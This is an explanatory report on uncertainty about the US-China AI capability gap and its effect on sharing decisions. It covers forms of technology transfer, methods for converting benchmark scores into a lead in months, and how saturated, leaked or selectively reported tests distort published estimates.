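# Uncertainty about the size of AI capability gaps and its effect on sharing decisions

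## What a capability gap is and why it matters for sharing

A state that is ahead of a rival in artificial intelligence may still have good reasons to share some of its technology or knowledge. Accidents with a badly controlled model can cause harm across borders, so helping with the rival's safety work can also protect the state that helps. Selling chips or services brings in money. Talks about incidents make it less likely that one side mistakes the other's accident for an attack. But the state may refuse to share because doing so could narrow its lead, and the rival might gain more from the deal than it does. To decide sensibly, its government needs to know how large the lead is and how much of it the deal would give up. Both estimates are uncertain, and errors in either affect the decision.

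Discussion of capability gaps is mostly about the United States and China. American developers have led on model capability for years, but Chinese developers have been catching up despite export restrictions on the best chips, according to the Associated Press report *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026).

### The basic terms

The leader is the state whose best AI is ahead. The rival is the competing state that would receive something from the leader. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and models lose that status quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. ABC News reported that it had dropped to ninth by mid-September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models.

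The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between the leader's and the rival's best models, in points on a stated scale. The lead is the same difference expressed as the number of months since the leader was where the rival is now. For example, if the leader's best model scores 60 on some test and the rival's scores 50, the gap is 10 points. If the leader's best model scored 50 eight months ago, the lead is eight months. If the leader then gives the rival something that immediately raises the rival's score to 55, a level the leader reached four months ago, the lead drops from eight months to four. Anything that raises a rival's capability in this way is a transfer, and the narrowing is the amount by which it shortens the lead, here four months.

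The same gap in points can correspond to different leads in months. If the leader had improved twice as fast, the same 10 points would be a lead of only four months. Analysts therefore have to convert a gap in points into time, and published estimates of the lead depend on how they do it.

Politicians and experts rarely say which quantity they mean. On 26 September 2026 US President Donald Trump said that the United States was leading "by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Eleven days earlier ABC News had quoted Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, who called the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile". Neither gave a scale, so it is hard to tell whether they disagree. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was probably "many years behind" in chips, according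 to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A country can be years behind in making chips and months behind in models, because it can buy, rent or stockpile chips and use the ones it has more efficiently.

### What a leader can transfer

The most complete way to transfer an existing model is to share its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, copy it, retrain it for new purposes and remove its safeguards without the developer's knowledge. The leader cannot take the weights back. If it shares those of its best model, the rival immediately closes the gap between their best models. But the weights do not include the methods used to produce them, so the leader's next model will reopen some of the gap unless the rival can build a successor of its own.

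Access through an interface gives the leader much more control. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the customer sends it requests and receives its answers. The developer can log the requests, refuse some of them, raise the price or close the account. But a competitor can collect the answers in bulk and train its own model to imitate them, a technique known as distillation. ABC News reported that the US government has accused Chinese developers of doing this on an "industrial scale". If the accusation is right, they have already narrowed the American lead through ordinary customer accounts, without any government deciding to share anything.

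Chips are a different sort of transfer because they contain no AI capability themselves. They supply the computing power to train and run models, and how much capability the recipient gets from them depends on its engineers and data. The buyer keeps the chips for their working life and can use them in ways the seller did not anticipate. The seller's main control is over quality, since it can sell an older generation and keep the newest for itself. A Chinese company that instead rents computing power in a foreign data center keeps the model it trained there after the contract ends, but has no chips.

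For a long time American export controls dealt mainly with the physical shipment of chips. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, released a rule that extends them to rented computing. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The unit measures how much arithmetic the chips can do. Linked data centers count together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading the work over several sites. A foreign data center that already has its chips also needs authorization if it later starts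 selling that much computing power to a Chinese customer. In the terms used here, the US government now treats the use of a chip, as well as its sale, as a transfer.

Research know-how is everything a laboratory has learned about making models, including which data to use, how to keep a large training run stable, and which promising ideas failed. It spreads through papers, conversations, and people who change jobs. A rival that receives it can apply it to every later model, whereas weights become outdated. It is also the hardest transfer to measure, because nobody can say how long the rival would have needed to learn the same things alone.

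That leaves safety methods, such as procedures for testing a dangerous model before release or for keeping people in charge of it. A recipient keeps these as permanently as any other knowledge, but they are the form of sharing that the US and Chinese governments are willing to discuss. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Whether such an exchange transfers capability depends on its content. Advice on when to alert the other side's officials does not make a model more capable, but a detailed test of what a model can do in biology or computer security could help a developer improve it, because learning precisely where a model fails also shows what to work on. Incident reports raise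 a similar problem. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that an incident channel's durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

### Capability that flows out of China

Capability moves from the leader to others, but it also moves toward the leader through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer that publishes weights transfers the model in the most complete way possible, to every country at once, including its competitors, and cannot undo it.

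China promotes open AI models as part of its foreign policy. The Daily Jagran (2026), an Indian news outlet, describes a Chinese approach that favors wide adoption and open models, with developing countries as a main audience. President Xi Jinping urged other governments in July to use open-source AI, and at a summit in New Delhi he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so for a few weeks in the summer of 2026 anyone with the hardware could run the model that Artificial Analysis ranked third in the world for capability.

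If the United States refuses to share, it withholds only the difference between the best American model and the best one that is free to download, and that difference may be small for many purposes. American laboratories can also study whatever Chinese developers publish, while Chinese laboratories cannot study closed American models in the same way. This gives the United States the better view of the other country's position, at least where models are published.

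### Absolute and relative gains

Two cafés on the same street could get a discount by buying their coffee beans together. The smaller one would save 200 euros a month and the larger one 500. Both would gain in absolute terms, but the larger café would gain 300 euros a month relative to the smaller one. If it spent that money on lowering its prices, the smaller café might lose more income from customers than it saved on beans, in which case the smaller café would have done better to refuse the discount. If the cafés were in different towns, the smaller one would not have this reason to refuse, because the larger one couldn't use the extra 300 euros to take its customers.

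The risk of sharing depends on both how much the other side gains and what it can do with that gain. Senior American officials have taken an extreme view of the second question. Trump told reporters on 13 September that he wanted to preserve the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). A few days earlier, Bessent had said that if China pulled away on AI "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Taken literally, these statements imply that only one country can succeed. Almost any narrowing of the gap would then outweigh almost any benefit of sharing, and there would be little point in measuring the narrowing carefully.

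Xi has described the competition between the two countries in nearly opposite terms. On arriving in Washington in September, he called for a race in which each side catches up with the other, with no winner or loser, as The Korea Times reported in *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). He was speaking of the whole relationship, not only AI. Each position suits the country that takes it, since a country that is behind has reason to praise catching up and a country that is ahead has reason to say that first place decides everything. Political scientists have long disputed how often states turn down a profitable deal because the other side would profit more.

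### American policy in late 2026

The US says it will not share its technological lead with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump said on 26 September, as reported in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*. Three days later he gave a commercial reason, saying working with Xi on AI governance would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. His objection goes beyond sharing technology, because it also covers common rules, which need not raise anyone's capability.

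Even so, the United States and China announced after the September summit that they would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times reported that Bessent announced this agreement in an interview on 20 November, and also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

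A lead can be used to argue for opposite policies. In May, Bessent said that the United States could hold productive talks with China "because we are in the lead", and that he doubted the same talks would happen if China were as far ahead (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). In September, Trump gave the size of the lead as his reason for not cooperating. The two statements are compatible if Bessent meant holding talks and Trump meant cooperating on technology. But neither man said how large a lead his argument needed, or what he would conclude if the lead turned out to be half as long as he thought.

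The refusal to share is also only partial. American companies may sell China the H200, a chip from Nvidia's second tier, if they obtain a license. Bessent said on 20 November that it was the most advanced chip China could buy, and that China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own supply, according to The Straits Times. China wants the United States to loosen its restrictions on more advanced chips, The Korea Times reported. American officials have therefore judged that selling one grade of chip would narrow the American lead by an acceptable amount and that selling a better grade would narrow it too much, whether or not they estimated the narrowing in months.

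### Two separate questions

An estimate of that kind can be wrong in either direction. Suppose a government believes its lead is twelve months when it is really six. If it considers handing over the weights of its best model, it will expect to lose twelve months of lead, double the true figure, which will make it more likely to refuse. If it instead considers a chip sale that it correctly expects to shorten its lead by four months, it will think eight months remain afterward when only two do, and the same mistake will make it too relaxed about the sale. It is therefore an open question whether uncertainty about the gap makes governments overestimate the narrowing, and the answer may depend on the form of transfer.

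A shared assessment is a measurement of capability whose method and result both rivals accept. It could correct a mistaken estimate and ease the fear that the other side is secretly gaining more. But a government may know exactly how much the gap narrows and still refuse to share, because it believes that first place decides everything. The result might also complicate talks. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, argues that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation. An agreed figure that showed a short lead would strengthen that belief.

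## How test scores are turned into a lead in months

Test results are percentages, which can't be converted directly into months. An analyst first combines results from many tests into one score for each model, then works out how long the leader took to improve from the rival's score to its own. Both steps require the analyst to make choices, so for one pair of countries on one day in April 2026, the same published scores can give a lead of six and a half months or almost eleven.

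### Item response theory

Two students may both score 70 percent on different exams, even if one exam was much harder. Item response theory, a method from psychological testing, accounts for this by jointly estimating each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, uses the method with models as the students and test tasks as the questions. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) published the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

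Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance p that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The probability is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty. It approaches 100 percent as ability rises above difficulty and zero as ability falls below it.

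A gap in ability is easier to understand as a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Under this formula, a model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels out the difficulty, so the ratio depends only on the difference between their abilities. A given gap therefore means the same ratio of odds on every task.

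CAISI scales its ability scores like chess ratings, so a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by 10, and a lead of any size multiplies them by 10^(gap/400). CAISI put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. The gap is 460 points, and 10^(460/400) is about 14, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61 percent of the time.

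Each score has a 95 percent confidence interval of 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the gap is uncertain by about 40 points either way, and the ratio of odds is between 11 and 18. These ranges cover only statistical noise, and a different choice of tests could change the gap by more than 40 points.

CAISI gets these scores by starting with a table of which models solved which tasks, then searching for the model abilities and task difficulties that best reproduce it. Estimating difficulty matters because not every model has taken every test. Older models took older tests, but the method can place all models on one scale as long as some took both older and newer tests. For its chart of progress over time, CAISI used 16 tests and 35 models. It weighted five domains equally (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), as well as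 the tests within each domain.

The 14-fold figure applies to one task at a time, and the average scores don't show it. Suppose both models always solve a third of the tasks on a test and never solve another third. On the remaining tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeds half the time and GPT-5.5 succeeds 93 percent of the time. Their averages would be 50 and 64 percent, a seemingly modest difference.

CAISI uses the simplest version of the theory, which gives each model a single ability for everything from mathematics to hacking and assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. But DeepSeek V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics and fell far behind on some other tests, so its 800 points average over gaps of quite different sizes.

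### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other widely used scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. It also combines many tests into one number per model. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The zero point is arbitrary. In the scores that Epoch AI used for an analysis in September 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 158.67 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.24. An ECI point is a much larger unit than a CAISI point, so the gap that CAISI measured as 460 points is 9.4 points on the ECI.

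Epoch AI's scores for old models also change when it adds data and refits the index. In October 2025, Epoch described 7 points as similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in the September 2026 data they were 3 points apart. Combining a gap from one edition with a rate of progress from another therefore requires checking that the scale has not changed between them.

The rate of progress changed in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch. The best score among models without this kind of reasoning had risen by 6 points a year. A seven-month lead would equal 3.5 points at the old rate and about 8 at the new one.

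### From points to months

One way to convert a score gap into months is to look up when the leader reached the rival's score. The other is to divide the gap by the leader's yearly progress. The two methods sometimes agree almost exactly. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, its ECI score was 157.33. The best American score had passed that level on 5 March, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which gives a lead of 4.4 months by the first method. The best American model in July was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 5.15 points above Kimi K3. Dividing that gap by the leader's progress of 14 points a year also gives 4.4 months.

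The two calculations agree less well for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It came out on 24 April 2026, 8.5 months after the American record passed its score with OpenAI's release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. That fits what CAISI found with its own selection of tests, also by matching the model to GPT-5. Such close agreement between two organizations with different methods is decent evidence that the figure is about right for that model. Dividing, however, gives 10.7 months, because a sudden jump by the leader immediately adds months to the result. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro one day before DeepSeek's release, with a score of 161.71, well above the trend line.

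Matching dates has a different weakness, because the answer depends on when the count starts. CAISI counts from the release of the American model that the rival has equaled. Epoch, in its comparison of the two countries, counts from the last day on which the United States had nothing better, and it treats scores within one point of each other as equal. GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are equal under that rule, so the count starts when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro on 7 October 2025, which gives a lead of 6.5 months. GPT-5 Pro scored 150.29, 1.05 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro. If it had scored a tenth of a point less, it would have counted as equal too, and the count would have started with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November, giving a lead of 5.2 months. Epoch's 90 percent interval for GPT-5 Pro runs from 148.88 to 152.47, so a tenth of a point is far too small a difference for the index to detect reliably.

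Errors in the rival's score matter as much. Epoch's interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.74 to 159.70. Even if every American score were exactly right, the low end would put Kimi K3 about seven months behind and the high end less than three. That range is wide for a model that many tests cover, which is a reason to prefer averages over many months to an estimate based on a single release.

Averages also reduce the effect of release timing. A rival's measured lag behind the leader's old record grows by one day every day until the rival releases a better model, and then it drops suddenly. In a comparison that runs to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The range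 shows how the lead changed over three years, not the margin of error around the average.

All of these calculations measure how long ago the leader was at the rival's current level. They don't predict how long the rival will need to catch up. The rival may take less time than the leader did, because it can learn from what the leader has published, or more time if it has fewer chips.

### Why eight points became four months

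Epoch's best-known figure for 2026 looks inconsistent with its own trend. Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points and four months. At the trend of 14 points a year, however, a gap of 8 points equals almost seven months. A change of scale does not explain the mismatch, since GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are between 8 and 9 points apart in both editions of the index.

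Most of the difference comes from Epoch's rule for deciding whether an open model has caught up. Epoch draws random samples from its collection of test scores, with replacement, and refits the index to each one. It then compares the open model with each former record holder in every sample. Epoch counts the open model as having plausibly caught up with an older closed model if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples, even if the closed model comes out ahead in the other 95 percent.

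Epoch also reports an average lead of six months without this allowance, when the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's. The remaining difference between six and seven months is small, and some difference is expected because the frontier moves in steps while the trend line is smooth.

At 14 points a year, the difference between a four-month and a six-month lead is about 2.3 points. The rule gives the open model these 2.3 points, which it may have but has not shown. The rule therefore also makes the lead look shorter when the data are worse. With fewer tests, the scores would vary more, an open model would more easily come out ahead in 5 percent of the samples, and Epoch would report that the open model had caught up with a more recent model. For a government that wants its best guess of the lead, six or seven months is the better figure from this analysis, and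 four is closer to a lower bound.

Epoch adds that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and because closed developers do not always release their best models.

The same rule helps explain why Epoch's two long-run averages differ so much. Epoch reported that open models trailed closed ones by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months over nearly the same period. The two comparisons overlap, since almost all leading Chinese models are open and the American frontier models are closed, but only the three-month estimate used the 5 percent allowance, if Epoch calculated it as it did the later one. Another reason for the difference is that Meta's open models count as open but not Chinese, and for short periods in 2024 the best of them was ahead of the best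 Chinese model.

### The published estimates

In its next assessment, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that the Beijing company's model was similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall capability and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber capability. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, so the release dates imply a lead of about six months overall and four in cyber. CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber, which avoids assuming that one ability covers everything.

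The estimated overall lead fell from eight months in April to six in June. Some of that drop may reflect a real change, since the Chinese developers had released a better model, but the list of tests also changed. The May evaluation included abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly, and the July assessment did not.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British counterpart of CAISI, also tested GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks. On narrow tasks, AISI too found it level with Opus 4.6, which is four months older. On cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack, it was level only with Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI's estimate of a four to seven month gap takes its low end from the narrow tasks and its high end from the cyber ranges. For open models released from January to September 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

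Srinivas Padmanabhuni, a technology executive, told NDTV that what took ten months now takes four, and that soon there would be no gap. He was comparing the top of the old range with the bottom of the new one. The midpoints fell from eight months to five and a half. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a newer estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Epoch and the institute use different methods, so this doesn't show that the lead grew again after the summer.

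Developers make their own estimates. Roy reports in *DeepSeek says its new V4 models trail OpenAI and Google by months* that DeepSeek claimed in April that the models were three to six months behind those two companies. CAISI's estimate for V4 was eight months.

Two press figures from autumn 2026 seem to contradict each other. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports a gap of 3 percent, which Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, calculated in October. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, 27 November 2026) reports a lead of up to nine months. The table lists both with the other estimates.

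| Source | Date | Models compared | Domain | Estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best US models | General | 7 months on average | 4 to 14 months, as the lead varied over time |
| DeepSeek, in Roy | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and leading US models | General | 3 to 6 months | Developer's own claim |
| CAISI | 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, level with GPT-5 | Five domains | About 8 months | ±28 points on each score; none in months |
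| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open and best closed models | General | 4 months, or 6 on best estimates | Gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11) |
| CAISI | 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2, level with GPT-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months, from release dates | None in months |
| CAISI | 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2, level with Opus 4.6 | Cyber | About 4 months, from release dates | None in months |
| UK AISI | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2, level with Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.5 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months | Range comes from two kinds of test |
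| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Business Times | 5 October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's best model | LiveBench | 3 percent | None given |
| Epoch AI | 16 October 2026 | Open and closed models | Cyber | 6 to 7 months | Range only |
| Tom's Hardware | 27 November 2026 | Chinese and Western models | General | Up to 9 months | Projection, not a measurement |

Excluding the percentage, the projection and the developer's claim, the estimates for general capability in 2026 range from four to eight months, and the four-month figure depends on Epoch's 5 percent rule. The cyber estimates range from four to seven months.

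Sources agree less about whether the gap is widening or shrinking. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that CAISI's chart from May shows the gap widening, while an independent index shows it roughly constant. Bloomberg Intelligence has reported the gap shrinking all year.

### "3 percent" and "nine months"

Many readers saw the 3 percent figure in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (9 October 2026). The article cites a report that Robert Lea, a senior analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, wrote four days earlier. Lea took his figures from LiveBench, a public ranking of language models, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. The difference is 2.3 points, or 2.8 percent of 83.4. His earlier figures were 15 percent at one point in 2026, 9 percent in May and, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with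 the US to a record-low 6%*, 6 percent in June.

A percentage like this depends heavily on the number you divide by. The two models lost 18.9 and 16.6 points on LiveBench, a difference of 14 percent. Percentages are misleading on the CAISI and Epoch scales, where zero has no meaning. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 37 percent below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale but 6 percent below it on Epoch's.

The choice of test matters too. China Daily also quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which put the American advantage at 2.7 percent in March, while Bloomberg Intelligence's figure was still about 9 percent two months later. The article also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who put the gap at two to three months, or about one model generation, but it gives no calculation for his estimate.

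Converting the 3 percent gap into months requires knowing when the best American model scored 81.1 on LiveBench. If that was nine months earlier, China was both 3 percent and nine months behind. American scores would then have risen by only about 3 points a year, which can happen on a test where the best models have little left to gain. In a real case from Epoch's index, Kimi K3 at its release in July scored only 3.2 percent below Claude Fable 5 but was more than four months behind.

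The nine-month figure has weaker support. Tom's Hardware started from a September estimate of three to six months, which it attributed to Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser. It then argued that Chinese developers were losing access to rented chips and that American companies were making distillation harder. If this slowed Chinese developers further, it wrote, the gap would grow to an estimated nine months. It cited no study that had measured a nine-month gap. Mozilla's announcement of its report on open-source AI gives the difference between open and closed models as a percentage, which is also 3 percent.

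Events between the two articles also explain part of the contrast. Tom's Hardware reported that by late November, Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, which is 28 percent lower. The new models explain only some of this difference, because Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks and added tests on which Chinese models did somewhat worse.

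Tom's Hardware also cited an Epoch finding that GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5 "in intelligence". This is probably Epoch's estimate of 16 October, which covers only cyber capabilities and so does not show how far apart the two countries were in other areas. It is the most recent of these figures based on a measurement in months.

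## How easy, leaked or selected tests distort the gap

When CAISI compared GPT-5.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, the two models tied on one mathematics test but scored 39 points apart on a hacking test. Anyone who had seen only one of these results would badly misjudge the gap. Easy tests hide a gap, and so do tests whose questions have leaked into a model's training data. Developers also choose which results to publish.

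### Ceilings

CAISI used item response theory to estimate that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task 20 percent of the time, its odds are 1 to 4. GPT-5.5's odds would then be 3.5 to 1, so it would solve the task 78 percent of the time, and the scores would differ by 58 points. On an easier task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 90 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 99 percent of the time. The gap in ability is the same, but the scores differ by only 9 points because no model can score above 100 percent.

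A very hard test also hides the gap. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 1 percent of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solves about 12 percent.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a test as saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models. Of the 60 widely used tests in that study, 29 had high or very high saturation, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). Even among tests less than two years old, the saturation rate was 43 percent, compared with 55 percent for those more than five years old.

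CAISI's table from May contains both saturated tests and tests that still separate the models:

| Test | Subject | Access | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | High-school mathematics | Public | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | High-school mathematics | Public | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | High-school mathematics | Public | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | Public | 79% | 74% | 5 |
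| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | Public | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | Public | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Semi-private | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench | Translating software between languages | Private | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | Public | 71% | 32% | 39 |

Part of this pattern is a ceiling effect. Both models score 90 percent or more on mathematics and GPQA-Diamond, which leaves little room for a difference. But that doesn't explain why the gap is larger on ARC-AGI-2 than on FrontierScience. GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent on both, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 percent on FrontierScience and 46 percent on ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek V4 Pro may be better at science problems than at abstract puzzles, or it may have trained on material close to FrontierScience, which is public, and the scores alone are not enough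 to tell.

Item response theory works with odds, so it can in principle recover a 14-fold difference even from scores of 99 and 90 percent. In practice, the result depends on a handful of questions. SMT 2025 has 58 questions, so a model at 90 percent misses about six and a model at 99 percent misses fewer than one. If the answer key has a single mistake, both models lose credit for that question, and the apparent ratio falls from 14 to about 5.

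When models score near the maximum on a test, even their ranking can change. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Mythos Preview on SMT 2025 by 97.8 percent to 95.0, a difference of less than two questions. But on PortBench, Mythos Preview scored 80.1 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 41.7.

Saturation is not always a defect. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* points out that if a test was valid to begin with, saturation means models can now do the task. If high-school competition mathematics were all that mattered, the United States and China would be level.

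### Leaked questions

Developers train models on large amounts of text, which can include test questions and their answers. A model that has memorized an answer responds correctly without having the ability the question is meant to test. Developers can filter out exact copies, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that this is not enough, because paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and text written by other models may still point toward the right answer. A developer that distills a competitor's model could therefore pick up leaked answers without ever seeing the test.

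*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports direct evidence of leakage across 20 tests. Some base models, which have had only the first and most general stage of training, reproduced whole test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for the leaked questions lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking.

Leakage can shrink the measured gap even when it affects both countries equally. Suppose that without leakage the leader's model would solve 90 of 100 questions and the rival's would solve 50, but both have memorized the same 20 questions, which are typical of the test. The leader's model would have solved 18 of those anyway, so it gains only 2 points, while the rival's would have solved 10 and so gains 10. The gap falls from 40 points to 32. If only the rival's model had seen the questions, the gap would be 30 points,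 and if only the leader's had, it would be 42.

The best available estimate of the effect in months comes from *How far behind are open models?*, a blog post that uses 17 tests, eight of them private. For each test, the post sets score thresholds, usually 5 points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open one. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. Open models trail by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private tests. Counting only Chinese open models gives nearly the same results from mid-2024 onward.

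Leakage and training toward the test probably explain only part of that four-month difference. All three tests that the post classes as reasoning are private, so the private tests may cover more of what open models are bad at. American developers have also had some contact with the private tests. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. When a closed model is tested on the ARC puzzles, the puzzles pass through its developer's servers. This contact could raise the American scores and make the gap look larger than it is.

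### Selected results

A developer can mislead by choosing which correct results to publish. On the five tests in CAISI's table with the smallest differences, GPT-5.5 averages 94 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro averages 91 percent. On the other four, they average 77 and 49 percent. A developer could therefore truthfully report a gap of 3 points or 28 points, depending on which group of tests it cited.

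CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 trailed the leading models by eight months. By CAISI's reading, DeepSeek's published scores put V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. But DeepSeek itself claimed a lag of three to six months. It wrote in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that the model fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in reasoning, and its internal test of agent work put V4 close to Opus 4.5, which was then five months old. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* took the paper as an admission that V4 was roughly half a year behind. CAISI and DeepSeek therefore disagree by less than the two-month and eight-month figures suggest.

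Coding results conflict more sharply. ChinaTechNews.com reported in July that GLM-5.2 had topped the global ranking in agentic coding, in which a model completes a programming job on its own. GLM-5.2's developer placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

In September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported 74.2 percent on the coding test DeepSWE, against 74.0 for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A margin of 0.2 points on one test is too small to put DeepSeek ahead. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that developers can raise their scores on public tests by building many practice tasks that closely mimic them. Such practice differs from leakage because the model does learn something, but the skill may not extend far beyond the test.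 Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the team's own set of four agent tests, but the team still prefers Fable for daily work.

American companies select results too. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), OpenAI, Meta and Google have tested several variants of their models on "chatbot arenas", public rankings based on users' votes. If a company publishes only its best variant's result, that result reflects luck as well as ability.

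### The dispute over CAISI's private tests

Testers usually address leakage with a held-out test, which they keep private so that developers can't train on it. But outsiders can't inspect the tasks in PortBench, CAISI's own held-out test, for a bias toward American models or rerun them. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, whose export-control office restricts China's access to chips. In 2025, the department announced an earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek under a headline about "shortcomings and risks". The Decoder wrote that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda".

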